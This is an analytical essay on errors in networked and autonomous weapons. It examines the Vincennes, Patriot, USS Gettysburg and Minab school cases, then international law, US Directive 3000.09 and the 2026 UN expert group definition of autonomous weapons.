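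Expiry dates help prevent old records from being treated as current. The expiry period has to start at the original observation, because otherwise each copy would restart it. The period also needs to differ by target. A moving truck's position may be useless after a minute, while a building's use might need a new check every few months. After the expiry date, the label should change from "hostile" to "unknown".

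The same rule would be dangerous for entries that protect people. If a hospital's entry on a no-strike list expired because nobody had time to renew it, its patients would be exposed to attack. Such entries should stay in force until someone has confirmed that they are wrong.

Independent confirmation can catch errors that labels and dates miss. In 1979, somebody left a training tape in a computer at the North American Aerospace Defense Command, and officers at first believed that a Soviet attack was under way. Scharre recounts that early-warning radars, which scanned the sky and had no connection with the tape, showed there was no attack. A second computer reading the same tape would have appeared to confirm one. By the formula above, two sources whose errors have a correlation of 0.9 count as 1.05 independent sources, while two with a correlation of 0.1 count as 1.8.

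The best second source is therefore one that works in a different way, such as a camera to check a radar. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) notes that using different sensor principles can reduce the influence of factors common to both sensors but not eliminate it. Heavy rain, for instance, may hamper both a camera and a radar. A ship's crew with only seconds to decide can't wait for confirmation, so it should have a second sensor watching the same area before any missile appears.

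Limits on the rate of engagement reduce the number of attacks that follow from an error, though they don't make errors less likely. Scharre compares a person who approves each engagement to a circuit breaker, because the pause keeps one failure from leading straight to the next. A rule could also allow two attacks based on a new label, then require someone to check the results before the third. If a shared error affected all ten weapons in the earlier example, that rule would cut the mistaken attacks from ten to two, provided the check revealed the error.

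A ship facing eight missiles can't pause after two shots, so close defence needs other limits, such as a narrow sector in which automatic fire is allowed. For planned strikes, the two-attack rule can work even without a link. A commander with ten stand-alone drones can launch two and find out what they hit before deciding whether to launch the other eight.

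## Networked errors in practice: four cases

The four cases below, like most accidents, had more than one cause. People who were rushed, poorly prepared or too trusting acted on faulty or incomplete data, and the network's share of the failure is not easy to separate from theirs. In three cases, US forces fired on aircraft that posed no threat, and in the other they struck a school. No weapon chose its target without any human involvement, although the Patriot case came close.

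### USS Vincennes and Iran Air flight 655, July 1988

On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser Vincennes was exchanging fire with Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when an Iran Air Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, a joint civilian and military airport. About seven minutes after take-off, the cruiser fired two missiles at the airliner and killed all 290 people on board. Captain Will Rogers believed he was firing at an Iranian F-14 fighter descending towards his ship.

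The ship's recordings contradict him. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the US Navy's investigation, found that the airliner had climbed steadily inside a civil air corridor and had answered IFF queries with a civilian code. Vincennes had the Aegis air-defence system, whose radar and computers both had the correct altitude for the aircraft.

The crew made at least two mistakes with this correct data. An operator had aimed the IFF query at the area around the airport and left it there as the airliner flew away. He then reported a reply that probably came from a military aircraft at Bandar Abbas, so the crew started calling the airliner an F-14. Crew members also called out falling altitudes while the aircraft was climbing. Fogarty's investigators attributed this to stress and to "scenario fulfillment", meaning that people who expected an attack fitted what they saw to that expectation.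 The displays also made the altitude mistake more likely, because the large screens in the control room left out altitude. An operator had to compare successive numbers on a small readout to tell whether an aircraft was climbing.

The network may have added a separate error. Vincennes shared tracks with nearby ships over Link 11, an older relative of Link 16. The cruiser first gave the airliner track number 4474, while the frigate USS Sides was tracking the same aircraft as 4131. When the system matched the two tracks, it kept the frigate's number. The number 4474 then went to a military aircraft more than 100 miles away, which was descending. Shortly before firing, Rogers asked what 4474 was doing and was told that it was descending, which was true of the military aircraft but not of the airliner. *The Vincennes Incident: Another Player on the Stage?* (Nancy Roberts and Kristen Dotterway,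 1995) examines the reuse of the track number.

This explanation is persuasive for that one exchange, and it describes a mistake that a ship working alone would have been much less likely to make. It doesn't account for the F-14 label, which came from one badly aimed query on one console. Fogarty's team also had the recordings and still attributed the false altitude reports to stress. The reused number probably confirmed a belief the crew already held. If they had thought the object was an airliner, a report that it was descending would have puzzled them, and somebody might have checked.

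Two people were in a good position to catch the mistake. An officer on Vincennes told Rogers that the aircraft might be commercial, and Rogers acknowledged the remark. On Sides, Commander David Carlson was watching the same aircraft on his own radar and judged that it was no threat. His judgment was independent because it came from a different radar and crew, but he never pressed it on Rogers. He later recalled assuming that the crew of a cruiser with such advanced equipment must know something he didn't.

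Lack of time explains part of this. According to Fogarty, Rogers decided to fire 3 minutes and 40 seconds after learning of a possible air threat, and he was directing a gun battle throughout. But Sides would have needed about five seconds to radio that the aircraft was climbing.

### The Patriot and the US Navy F/A-18, April 2003

On 2 April 2003, ten days after a Patriot battery shot down the British Tornado ZG710, Patriot units in Iraq destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. This time the battery was connected to its battalion headquarters, which coordinates several batteries and can order them to fire or hold fire.

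The network showed a ballistic missile that did not exist. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference in the radar. Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, worked on Patriot for more than 35 years and led the Army's study of the human causes of both shootdowns.

A false track alone should not have been enough to launch an interceptor, because commanders had added a safeguard after the loss of the Tornado. They left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that somebody would take another look before anything fired. The combination worked like this:

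| | Launchers on standby | Launchers ready |
|---|---|---|
| **Semi-automatic mode** | Nothing fires | An interceptor fires only if an operator approves |
| **Automatic mode** | Nothing fires | An interceptor fires unless an operator stops it |

When the false missile appeared, the officer directing the battle at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The officer wanted the batteries to prepare, and in semi-automatic mode they would have. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. Hawley thinks the officer either didn't know the batteries' mode or forgot it in the rush.

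The interceptor then flew to where the missile should have been. In the last part of its flight, it searched for a target with its own radar seeker and found the F/A-18, which in Hawley's words was "simply in the wrong place at the wrong time".

In an earlier report, *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, Hawley (2007) writes instead that the system misclassified the jet itself as a ballistic missile. The remedy depends on which account is right. A narrower target profile might have stopped the system from mistaking a jet for a missile, but it would do much less against interference that looks like a missile and corresponds to no object. The 2017 account is probably the better guide because it is more detailed and explains the interceptor's path. This is hard to confirm, since the Army's investigation reports are classified.

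The headquarters officer and the battery crews could still have destroyed the interceptor in flight. An Army board concluded that they had enough evidence to do so and recommended a reprimand for the officer. Hawley calls this conclusion hindsight bias, and he has a good case, because the people involved had only seconds and no particular reason to think the track was false. The board's criticism of the crews' training, which the British inquiry into the Tornado also made, is better supported. Tests before the war had shown that Patriot's software sometimes misclassified objects, but Hawley reports that the operators' training didn't cover this.

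The safeguard failed because it gave headquarters the final decision without making clear what that decision would do. Staff there believed they were still one step away from firing. They would have known otherwise if a display had shown each battery's mode next to the status of its launchers, or if a rule had required anyone readying a launcher in automatic mode to say "engage". Either change would have taken very little effort.

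Patriot units fired in 11 engagements during the invasion. They intercepted missiles in nine and shot down friendly aircraft in two, or 18%. That percentage depends heavily on how many missiles Iraq launched. The chance that a friendly aircraft near a Patriot battery would come under fire was far lower.

The US Air Force responded by withdrawing the Patriot units' authority to fire, even in self-defence. This made another such accident much less likely, but the units now had to wait for permission that could easily arrive too late to stop a ballistic missile. Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles, so it is unknown whether the delay would have let one through.

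### USS Gettysburg, December 2024

The main problem in the Gettysburg case was that information the crew should have had on screen was missing. In the early hours of 22 December 2024, the cruiser was the air-defence ship for the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The Houthi movement in Yemen had just attacked the carrier group with drones and missiles. Several F/A-18 jets were returning to the carrier, and the cruiser's crew mistook two of them for anti-ship missiles.

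USS Gettysburg fired one interceptor at each of two friendly jets. The two airmen in one jet ejected just before it was hit. The pilot of the other accelerated, and the missile passed one to two plane lengths behind him, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. The crew also targeted a third friendly jet but did not fire at it.

A Navy jet normally shows a ship that it is friendly by answering IFF queries and by reporting its position and identity over Link 16. Neither method worked reliably that night. Air Force Times, summarising the Navy's investigation, reports that Link 16 had been degraded for weeks and failed altogether for about three hours that evening. The IFF equipment had several intermittent faults. TWZ reports that these included old replies that stayed on the screen and replies that the ship failed to match with tracks from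 CEC, the Navy's shared radar network. When that happens, a crew can have an excellent track of a jet's position with no sign that the jet is friendly. On Gettysburg, the two jets were labelled "unknown".

The three-hour Link 16 outage ended more than two hours before the ship fired, so it probably mattered less than the failures that persisted after the link came back, both in the IFF equipment and in the handling of the jets' position reports.

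Other sensors that might have helped were also limited. The cruiser had reduced its radar coverage so that a helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before firing. A radar aircraft overhead was having trouble with its radar.

A Navy officer told reporters that the IFF software fault was "not just a cruiser issue" and that the Navy had found it "across the board". A second opinion from another ship might therefore have been wrong in the same way. The Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in the Aegis system.

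### What the crew did not know about its own equipment

Just before the shootdown, a new shift took over in the cruiser's control room. According to The Washington Times (2025), the new operators didn't know that the IFF system was malfunctioning. They could therefore mistake a friendly aircraft's failure to answer a query for a sign that it was hostile.

Suppose 20 friendly jets and 2 enemy missiles approach a ship during one night, and missiles never reply to IFF. If the equipment works and only 1% of jets fail to reply, the ship can expect 0.2 silent jets and 2 silent missiles, so a silent object is a missile about 91% of the time. If the equipment misses half the replies, the ship can expect 10 silent jets and the same 2 missiles, so a silent object is a missile only about 17% of the time. These numbers are invented, but they show how much one sentence at the change of shift could have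 weakened the evidence of an attack.

The crew had other reasons for its mistake. It believed all friendly aircraft had landed. Not every unit involved had received the night's air defence plan, and commanders had changed the jets' tasks at short notice. Gettysburg had operated with the carrier group on only seven of the 45 days before the shootdown.

Even so, investigators concluded that people across the group had "sufficient information and the time required to prevent the incident" (quoted in Task & Purpose, *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*). They blamed the captain most and called his decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent". They also thought the admiral in charge of the group should have stopped the shot at the other jet.

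On the carrier, the group's lawyer noticed friendly symbols on an object that others had identified as an incoming missile. Then somebody called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." For almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement, the officer supervising the watch gave no order to hold or cease fire.

Those five minutes are the best-known detail of the case, but most of that delay made no difference to the two jets. The cruiser fired both missiles within about a minute, so only a very quick order could have prevented the second launch. The delay was most dangerous for the friendly jet that the crew had targeted but not yet fired at, and for anyone else still in the air. It also shows that the group had no practised way of turning a warning into an order. TWZ reports that some calls to cease fire went out, but that people ignored or didn't hear them.

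Accounts differ on how much the equipment mattered. The Navy's public summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), blames too little joint training, poor cohesion and a lack of "forceful backup", the Navy's term for subordinates who speak up firmly. It does not mention IFF or Link 16. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) reports that the investigators also criticised the crew for relying too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology. That criticism is fair only if the crew had been told about the faults, and the operators on duty apparently had not. Better training might well have prevented the shootdown, but so might a working IFF system, and the Navy's summary is therefore misleading on its own.

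### The school in Minab, February 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American campaign against Iran, at least two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, during morning lessons. People approved the strike, and the missiles flew to coordinates that officers at US Central Command had created. The case is therefore an example of how shared data can fail, not of how an autonomous weapon chooses a target.

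Counts of the dead differ considerably:

- Minab's prosecutor gave a final count of 156, including 120 pupils and 26 teachers, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026).
- Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults, or 182 in total, according to a CNN article carried by KEYT.
- In March, The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) put the toll at 175 or more, while the headline of WRTV's *Outdated intelligence blamed for US missile strike that killed 165* gave a lower figure.

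The prosecutor's count is the most detailed, though it comes from an official of the attacked country. Airwars, which records civilian casualties, published the names and ages of the dead. Its article *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike* refers to more than 100 schoolchildren, which fits either Iranian count.

The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which helps to develop targets, had labelled the building a military target when it passed the data to Central Command, according to people briefed on the preliminary inquiry cited in The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran*. The label had once been right, because the building used to belong to a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. But a wall had separated it from the compound for about a decade.

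The error arose because nobody updated the database entry when the building's use changed. The database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entries. The Decoder, relaying a Los Angeles Times report, adds that the database's automated replacement is years behind schedule and that the US government's audit office had pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020. Some target data that US forces used in Syria in the mid-2010s were 10 or 20 years old. An outdated entry like the one for Minab was therefore fairly ordinary for this system, though its result was exceptionally terrible.

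### The warnings before the strike

Several people had a chance to correct the label. An analyst recorded changes at the site in 2019 in a tool that was not linked to the target database. Other staff reviewed the building more than once without updating its entry. Analysts can also test the intelligence behind a target before a strike, an optional check called vetting, but it is unclear whether anyone requested this for the school.

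The most serious claim, about the last stage, comes from three sources who told CNN that the platform on which officers develop targets had repeatedly displayed warnings to re-verify old intelligence, and that senior officers bypassed them for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). If so, the system had a safeguard similar to the expiry dates proposed earlier, but the safeguard failed because officers could bypass the warnings.

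Lack of time is a weak excuse for a target like this one, because the building could not move and US planners had been compiling lists of Iranian targets for years. Even if 300 of the first 1,000 targets had each needed two hours of rechecking (invented figures), 15 analysts could have done the work in a week. Trained people may have been hard to find, though. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led the Pentagon's AI centre, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had withered as a career over two decades, but he also said a command had no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

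Warnings can also become less effective when there are too many of them. If most entries in an old database show the same alert, officers learn that it is of little use in judging any particular target. A warning that a building is within 100 metres of a school on a public map would be much harder to dismiss than one about old imagery. For this reason, some targeting experts have proposed automatically checking targets against services such as Google Maps.

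Sources disagree about whether AI contributed. In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to have caused the mistake, which was probably a human error of a kind common in wartime. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* goes further, suggesting that AI would have been unlikely to make such an error. In October, however, Bloomberg reported that the Pentagon's unpublished investigation attributes the mistake to overreliance on AI, flawed intelligence and outdated imagery.

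These accounts may be compatible. People created the wrong label and failed to correct it long before anyone used AI on a large scale, but software that turned old entries into a long list of ready targets could still have given officers more confidence in those entries and less time to check each one. Semafor's suggestion is more doubtful, because although image software could perhaps have spotted a playground, somebody would have had to ask it to examine the site instead of relying on the existing entry.

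The official findings could resolve much of this. Members of Congress said the general in charge had submitted a first version of the report in April and Central Command had held it since, according to a CNN report carried by Egypt Independent. Stewart and Ali (2026), in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, reported a demand for publication in July. By mid-October the Pentagon had still not released the report and planned to withhold it until after the 3 November elections, according to Crust News and Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026). The public explanation of the strike therefore rests almost entirely on unnamed officials, some of whom may have an interest in blaming another agency or a machine.

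### What sharing caused, carried and could have stopped

Sharing data played a different part in each case.

| Case | Error that sharing caused | Error that sharing carried | What better sharing could have added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes | Possibly the false report that the airliner was descending | Little, because the F-14 label came from the cruiser's own crew | The frigate's judgement that the aircraft was no threat |
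| Patriot and F/A-18 | None that is clearly established | An order that meant "prepare" at headquarters and "fire" at the battery | The batteries' mode, visible at headquarters |
| Gettysburg | Partly the "unknown" labels, when IFF replies failed to match shared tracks | Little | The jets' identity, and news of the IFF fault |
| Minab | None | The outdated military label | The analyst's note from 2019 |

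Sharing seldom created the original error. The clearest case in which it did is the reused track number on Vincennes, and even there the crew had already made up its mind for other reasons. Gettysburg is a borderline case because the IFF replies were lost partly where two systems had to be combined.

Minab is the clearest case of an error passed through a network. Central Command received a label that it had not produced and apparently did not check. Minab was also the second deadliest of the four cases, after Vincennes, and the only one in which the attackers had plenty of time.

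Better sharing might have prevented all four errors, but this is a weaker argument for networks than it looks, because in most of the cases somebody already had the decisive information. Carlson could see that the airliner was climbing, people around the Truman could see friendly symbols, and officers preparing the Minab strike reportedly saw warnings. A faster link would not have made Carlson speak up or stopped an officer from dismissing an alert. The Patriot case is different, because nothing in Hawley's account indicates that anyone at headquarters had both the batteries' mode and the danger in mind when the order went out.

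It therefore helps to separate the connection between machines from the connection between people. Vincennes and Sides shared tracks well enough to agree on a number for the airliner, but their captains did not discuss what it was. Both connections were weak between Gettysburg and the carrier, whose machines gave conflicting information and whose crews had hardly worked together. Funding tends to go to the machines. A standing rule allowing any ship to call "hold fire, I see a friendly" and requiring the shooter to answer would cost almost nothing, though a false call during a real missile attack could be fatal.

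A unit working entirely alone would not clearly have done better in any of these cases. A lone Vincennes would have kept its first track number, but it would probably still have read the wrong IFF reply. A lone Patriot battery in automatic mode, with its launchers ready, would have fired at the false missile without an order from headquarters. Gettysburg was nearly alone in practice because its main means of recognising friendly aircraft were failing, and that isolation was the problem. Only the Minab strike depended completely on data from elsewhere, and even there a drone searching alone for military buildings might have passed over the school or hit a different one.

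The pattern of missed warnings also needs some caution, because investigators work backwards from a disaster, and in a large organisation they can nearly always find someone who had doubts or a conflicting record. People also doubt correct decisions. If a ship's officers question one track in ten, and nearly all of those tracks turn out to be hostile, a captain who ignores the remark "possibly commercial" is less careless than he seems in hindsight. Nobody has published how often such doubts are right.

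### The cases that nobody investigates

All four cases come from a small and unrepresentative set. They became known because people died or an aircraft fell into the sea. When an operator checks again, decides that a supposed enemy aircraft is an airliner and holds fire, there is usually no inquiry.

It is impossible to work out from accidents alone how well people supervise weapons, because investigators' files leave out the attacks that people stopped. Suppose crews face 1,000 false alarms over several years and stop 996 of the attacks. They have caught 99.6% of the errors, but the files contain only the four accidents, and supervision failed in all of them. The files would look the same if crews had faced only eight false alarms and stopped four of the attacks, or 50%.

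A few near misses show some of what is missing. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of "close calls" between Patriot and friendly aircraft during the 1991 Gulf War, more than a decade before the shootdowns. The Army didn't act on them, and he thinks its success against Iraqi missiles had made it complacent. In February 2024 a German warship in the Red Sea fired at an American Reaper drone by mistake. Business Insider reports that a technical malfunction kept the missiles from reaching the drone, so a machine's failure happened to cancel a human error. The crew of Gettysburg never fired at the third friendly jet it had targeted. Public accounts don't explain why, although that decision may be the most useful one of the night for learning what makes people stop.

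Good decisions were probably far more common than these accidents suggest. By the time of the Gettysburg shootdown, Houthi forces had tried to attack US Navy forces more than 200 times, according to Air Force Times, and more than 30 American warships took part in the fighting over about two years. Crews must have sorted friends from enemies a great many times. But even if there were no other known shootdowns, crews may not have judged well each time, because some mistaken targets may have moved out of range or identified themselves just in time.

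The sample is also skewed towards the United States, which publishes more about its failures than Iran or Russia does, though it blacks out many names and conclusions. Other countries' networks may fail more often or in different ways without outsiders learning the details.

Armed forces could fill part of this gap with the recordings that Aegis and similar systems already make of their operators' actions. A navy could search them for every object that a crew first labelled hostile and later relabelled friendly or neutral, and note who raised the doubt, what evidence they had and how many seconds were left. Unlike the four accidents, those cases would show how often human judgement changes an outcome.

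## What law and policy require of each arrangement

A crew member who has doubts about a target may have a legal duty to act on them. The most detailed rules are in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The Protocol's definition of an attack includes defensive fire, so the rules cover a ship shooting at an approaching aircraft as well as a drone searching for tanks.

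Attackers must do everything feasible to verify that a target is a military objective. They must take all feasible precautions in choosing weapons and methods to avoid or at least minimise civilian harm. They must also cancel or suspend an attack once it is apparent that the target is not a military objective, or that civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. According to the ICRC, "feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, including the military ones. A crew with 13 seconds therefore has to do much less than a planning staff with a week.

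The United States, Israel, Iran and Türkiye have not ratified the Protocol. The ICRC considers the same duties part of customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined a treaty. The US military's law of war manual contains similar duties. The exact scope of the customary duties is still disputed.

### The duties applied to two weapons

The table applies these duties to two weapons from earlier examples. One is the drone without a command link that searches a valley for armoured vehicles. The other is the missile aimed at a launcher that image-recognition software found, and operators can redirect it.

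| Duty | Drone that nobody can recall | Missile that relies on others' data |
|---|---|---|
| Verify the target | People can check the profile, the area and recent photographs, all before launch | People can check the particular object, but often through labels that others produced |
| Choose weapons and methods that limit civilian harm | Set tighter limits on place, time and type of target, or use another weapon | Pick a better moment, or ask for a second look from another sensor |
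| Cancel or suspend | Impossible after launch | Possible while the command link works |

The commander's legal duties for the drone depend heavily on when the attack begins, and lawyers disagree about that. In the ICRC's view, it begins at activation, after which the weapon can select and strike targets without a person. On this reading, the commander must judge in advance every strike the drone might make, anywhere in its area and at any time while it is active, and allow for foreseeable changes. The ICRC's reading makes more sense, because if the attack began only when the drone selected a target, the law would require a judgement when nobody was there to make it.

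The ICRC gives the example of activating a weapon that searches for troop carriers where civilian vehicles could reasonably be expected to trigger it. This would be an indiscriminate attack, which the law prohibits. No treaty specifies an acceptable error rate, but a commander who knew that a search had a 33% chance of a wrong acceptance, as in the earlier invented example, would struggle to argue that a mistaken strike was unforeseeable.

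The type of target also matters, because a tank is a military objective by its nature, but a civilian truck becomes one only while soldiers are using it. A target profile can describe the truck but not how it is being used at the moment of the strike. The ICRC therefore wants a treaty to limit autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, which would allow a drone to search for battle tanks but not for propane tanks at petrol stations.

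The missile's operators have more information, so they must do more to verify the target. Commanders have to use up-to-date information from all sources reasonably available. They can't repeat every analyst's work, but relying on someone else's label is hard to defend when the label is old, the target can't move and a check would take an hour. If officers preparing the Minab strike did dismiss warnings to re-verify old intelligence, they could have obtained the information they needed without much difficulty.

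This seems to reward armed forces for knowing less. A force that sends a drone without a camera link can say that no further check was feasible, while a force with a live picture has to look at it. The ICRC answers that using an autonomous weapon can't justify skipping a precaution that another weapon would have made feasible. If a piloted drone on a fibre-optic cable was available and could have done the job, the attacker may have had to use it. That closes much of the loophole, but not where the force has no such drone within range.

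### Does the duty to cancel require a command link?

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires attackers to cancel an attack if it "becomes apparent" that the attack would be unlawful, but it does not specify to whom this must be apparent. If nobody is monitoring a drone, the duty arguably never arises. An attack can also be lawful even if it cannot be cancelled after launch, as when armies fire artillery shells.

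Michael Schmitt, an American law professor, is the best-known defender of the view that careful limits before launch can be enough. According to Castellanos-Jankiewicz, Schmitt holds that operators who deploy such a weapon remain responsible for the consequences, including for the assessment of precautions. On this view, the commander who chooses the valley, the hour and the target profile has made the judgement that the law requires, even if the drone strikes 20 minutes later.

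The comparison with shells works for short attacks, but it gets weaker the longer the drone stays in the air. Suppose groups of refugees pass through the valley at random, on average once every eight hours. The chance that at least one group arrives is about 2% during a ten-minute search and about 22% during a two-hour search. A commander can reasonably rely on what the valley looked like at launch when approving the shorter search, but not when approving the longer one, unless somebody can call the drone back.

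The ICRC argues that advance instructions are not enough, because the duty to cancel continues during the attack. It wants designers to make sure that users can monitor an autonomous weapon, intervene and deactivate it in time. But it also allows for weapons that users cannot control in this way, provided they have an effective way to destroy or neutralise themselves and a backup that shuts them down once they no longer serve their military purpose. The ICRC therefore doesn't require a command link in every weapon, and its position is closer to Schmitt's than it appears in the debate. It would, however, keep all autonomous weapons away from civilians, which would rule out many of the uses that make recall important.

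A Hague Convention of 1907 set an early precedent for requiring weapons to neutralise themselves once nobody controls them. It banned unanchored contact mines at sea unless they became harmless within an hour after the person who laid them lost control of them.

Castellanos-Jankiewicz doubts that limits set before launch can be relied on so heavily. He is concerned about the "unobserved window" after jamming cuts a drone off from its operator. He argues that only what people did before launch can then count towards liability, and that nobody can verify what the drone saw, even after the strike. The first point is right and important, but the second goes too far. Ukrainian investigators say they recovered readable code from the drone in Zaporizhzhia, and a drone can also transmit or store pictures. Designers could require such a record.

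The duty to choose weapons carefully probably settles more cases than the duty to cancel an attack. Article 57 does not clearly require a command link in every weapon, but where civilians may turn up and a weapon with a link is available, choosing a weapon without one is hard to justify as taking all feasible precautions. The link helps only if it brings the operator new information, which the weapon's own camera can provide.

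The same reasoning applies when a link fails. A commander on a front where jamming is routine can foresee that the weapon will probably lose its link near the target. The legal assessment before launch therefore has to include what the weapon will do after losing the link, and an operator's power to abort shouldn't count for much if jamming is likely to remove it.

### Responsibility when many people shape one attack

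In the earlier example, software mislabelled a water tanker as a launcher. If the missile kills the tanker's driver, probably no one involved has committed a war crime, because international criminal law generally requires intent and knowledge, and everyone believed they were attacking a launcher.

A state, by contrast, is responsible for the conduct of its armed forces, and a claim against it doesn't depend on convicting a particular officer. If someone could feasibly have rechecked the tanker and nobody did, the state has violated the duty to verify, even if several people share the failure. If its forces did everything feasible and still made a mistake, there may be no violation. This can also happen when people do all the work themselves.

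No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, but the general rules of international law on attacks apply to them. GIGA (2026), a think tank report, is therefore wrong to claim that no binding international law governs their use. The report fairly describes accountability for these weapons as murky in practice, because responsibility is spread across programmers, commanders and manufacturers.

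Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues that the law of war treats each attack as the result of one discrete decision, while networks and swarms produce attacks through many interactions. He also thinks a commander is unlikely to be prosecuted if a weapon kills unforeseeably while no one is observing it. He asks who intended the deaths in Zaporizhzhia, but this is a weak example because people reportedly sent that drone to a petrol station in a city. If they knew the station was civilian property, they intended an attack on a civilian object, whichever tank there the software picked. His argument is stronger where a commander sends a drone to attack real armoured vehicles in a valley and its software accepts a tractor as a target.

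He wants the companies that build these systems to be liable, and criticises the UN expert group for assigning them no responsibility. Company liability would make most sense when a supplier hides a known flaw or overstates how well its software recognises targets, but it shouldn't excuse the buyer. The ICRC says that using a weapon without being able to predict its effects is like "blind firing", and a commander who launches a drone without asking for its error rate comes close to that.

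The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026) welcomed draft UN wording that responsibility cannot pass to machines, and added that a chain of command must always be human. Both points are sound, but neither identifies who in a long chain of command must answer for a label that is seven years old. Armed forces could settle that by naming one officer for each planned strike who must confirm where the label came from and when somebody last checked it. That officer would then be responsible for a failure that is now shared so widely that no one answers for it.

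### The American standard

US Directive 3000.09 requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive doesn't define "appropriate". At the UN talks in 2018, American diplomats said that the right level varies with the weapon and the situation, and that judgment does not require manual control but can consist of decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon. A drone that nobody can recall can therefore meet the standard if commanders made those decisions soundly before launch.

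The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that the directive's definitions depend mainly on the operator's role in selecting and engaging targets, not on how sophisticated the technology is. Weapons that select their own targets normally need approval from senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. At both stages, the officials include the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They check, among other things, that the design allows for appropriate human judgement and that the weapon has been tested in realistic conditions. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

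This process suits a self-contained weapon better than a network. Officials can examine the drone and its software as one product, but the missile's target may come from a database and a recognition program. Because these are not weapons, they never go through the review, even if they do more to determine who dies than anything in the missile.

The White House ordered an update of the directive in June 2026. Tan argues that the Pentagon's definitions need updating but not an overhaul, and calls the lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means a critical gap. Clearer definitions would help officials decide which weapons to review, but they wouldn't settle how much judgement is appropriate or bring the target database into the review. A modest addition could cover the database by requiring officials to examine the outside data a weapon depends on and what the weapon does when those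 data are wrong or missing.

### Britain, China and Russia

Britain's standard resembles the American one. *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, the Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy paper, says that weapons which identify, select and attack targets must have "context-appropriate human involvement". The ministry accepts that this may mean real-time supervision or limits that people set beforehand. British policy therefore allows for both stand-alone and networked weapons. The government's 2025 defence review emphasised networked weapons, with plans for a "digital targeting web" that would connect sensors, decision makers and weapons by 2027. Context-appropriate involvement is harder to define in such a web, because the context differs for the analyst who labels an object and the officer who approves the strike.

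China's 2022 working paper for the UN talks distinguishes between acceptable and unacceptable autonomous weapons. Unacceptable weapons have five characteristics: they are lethal, operate without human control throughout the task, cannot be stopped once started, kill indiscriminately, and learn in ways that exceed human expectations. Acceptable weapons stay under human control, and people can suspend them at any time. The wording puts more weight on recall than the American or British standard does, but if a weapon must have all five characteristics to be unacceptable, almost none would qualify. A drone that nobody can recall would not count as unacceptable if it doesn't learn during its mission, or if its makers describe it as discriminating.

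Russia considers existing law adequate and has argued that each state should choose its own methods of human control. Jurist, a legal news service, reports that at the November 2026 conference Russia cited its 2024 working paper, in which it argued that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests and proceed by consensus. Under this position, there would be no specific requirements for command links or shared data, and Russia would decide for itself how the general rules apply to the drones it has reportedly used at Zaporizhzhia.

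### What the UN experts agreed in September 2026

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapon. On 4 September 2026, the convention's group of governmental experts adopted a report with elements for a possible instrument. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a blog post by the law scholar Aurel Sari, examines the working definition in paragraph 25 of the report. The definition covers any combination of weapons and technological components "operating together" that can identify a target, select it and engage it with loss of life, without intervention by a human operator.

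Earlier drafts referred to "functionally integrated" components. Sari explains the difference with a weather station that sends data to a missile battery. Under the old wording, the station was not part of the weapon because the battery can fire without the data. The new wording is looser. In a network, the sensor that finds a target and the computer that validates it may change from one attack to the next, so it may not be possible to determine in advance which combination is the weapon. Sari questions the chair's statement that the new wording means the same as the old.

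Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to review the legality of new weapons. Sari suggests that under the looser definition, sensors and software might also need this review merely because they could contribute to an autonomous attack. Such reviews could be useful because the decisive error often starts outside the weapon. But reviewing every radar in a network separately would be an enormous task, and it would miss mistakes that arise only when two systems exchange data.

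The definition also excludes most of the shared-data attacks in the Iran campaign, because an officer approved them. Even when a network finds, labels and ranks a target, a single human approval may take the whole process outside paragraph 25.

On the last day, according to an automatic transcript from the United Nations, the chair explained that the group understood the paragraph to classify systems by what they can do, not by what their designers intended. The group also distinguished between people picking out a specific group of targets, such as one particular formation, and people giving the system a category and letting it choose within it. Sending a weapon after five identified tanks would thus normally fall outside the definition, while sending it after any tank in a valley would fall inside.

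Because the definition emphasizes capability, a missile that normally waits for approval but can search for a new target after jamming should count as autonomous, even if its link works on most days. This is stricter than a definition based on normal use, and it would discourage states from treating the search mode as just a backup.

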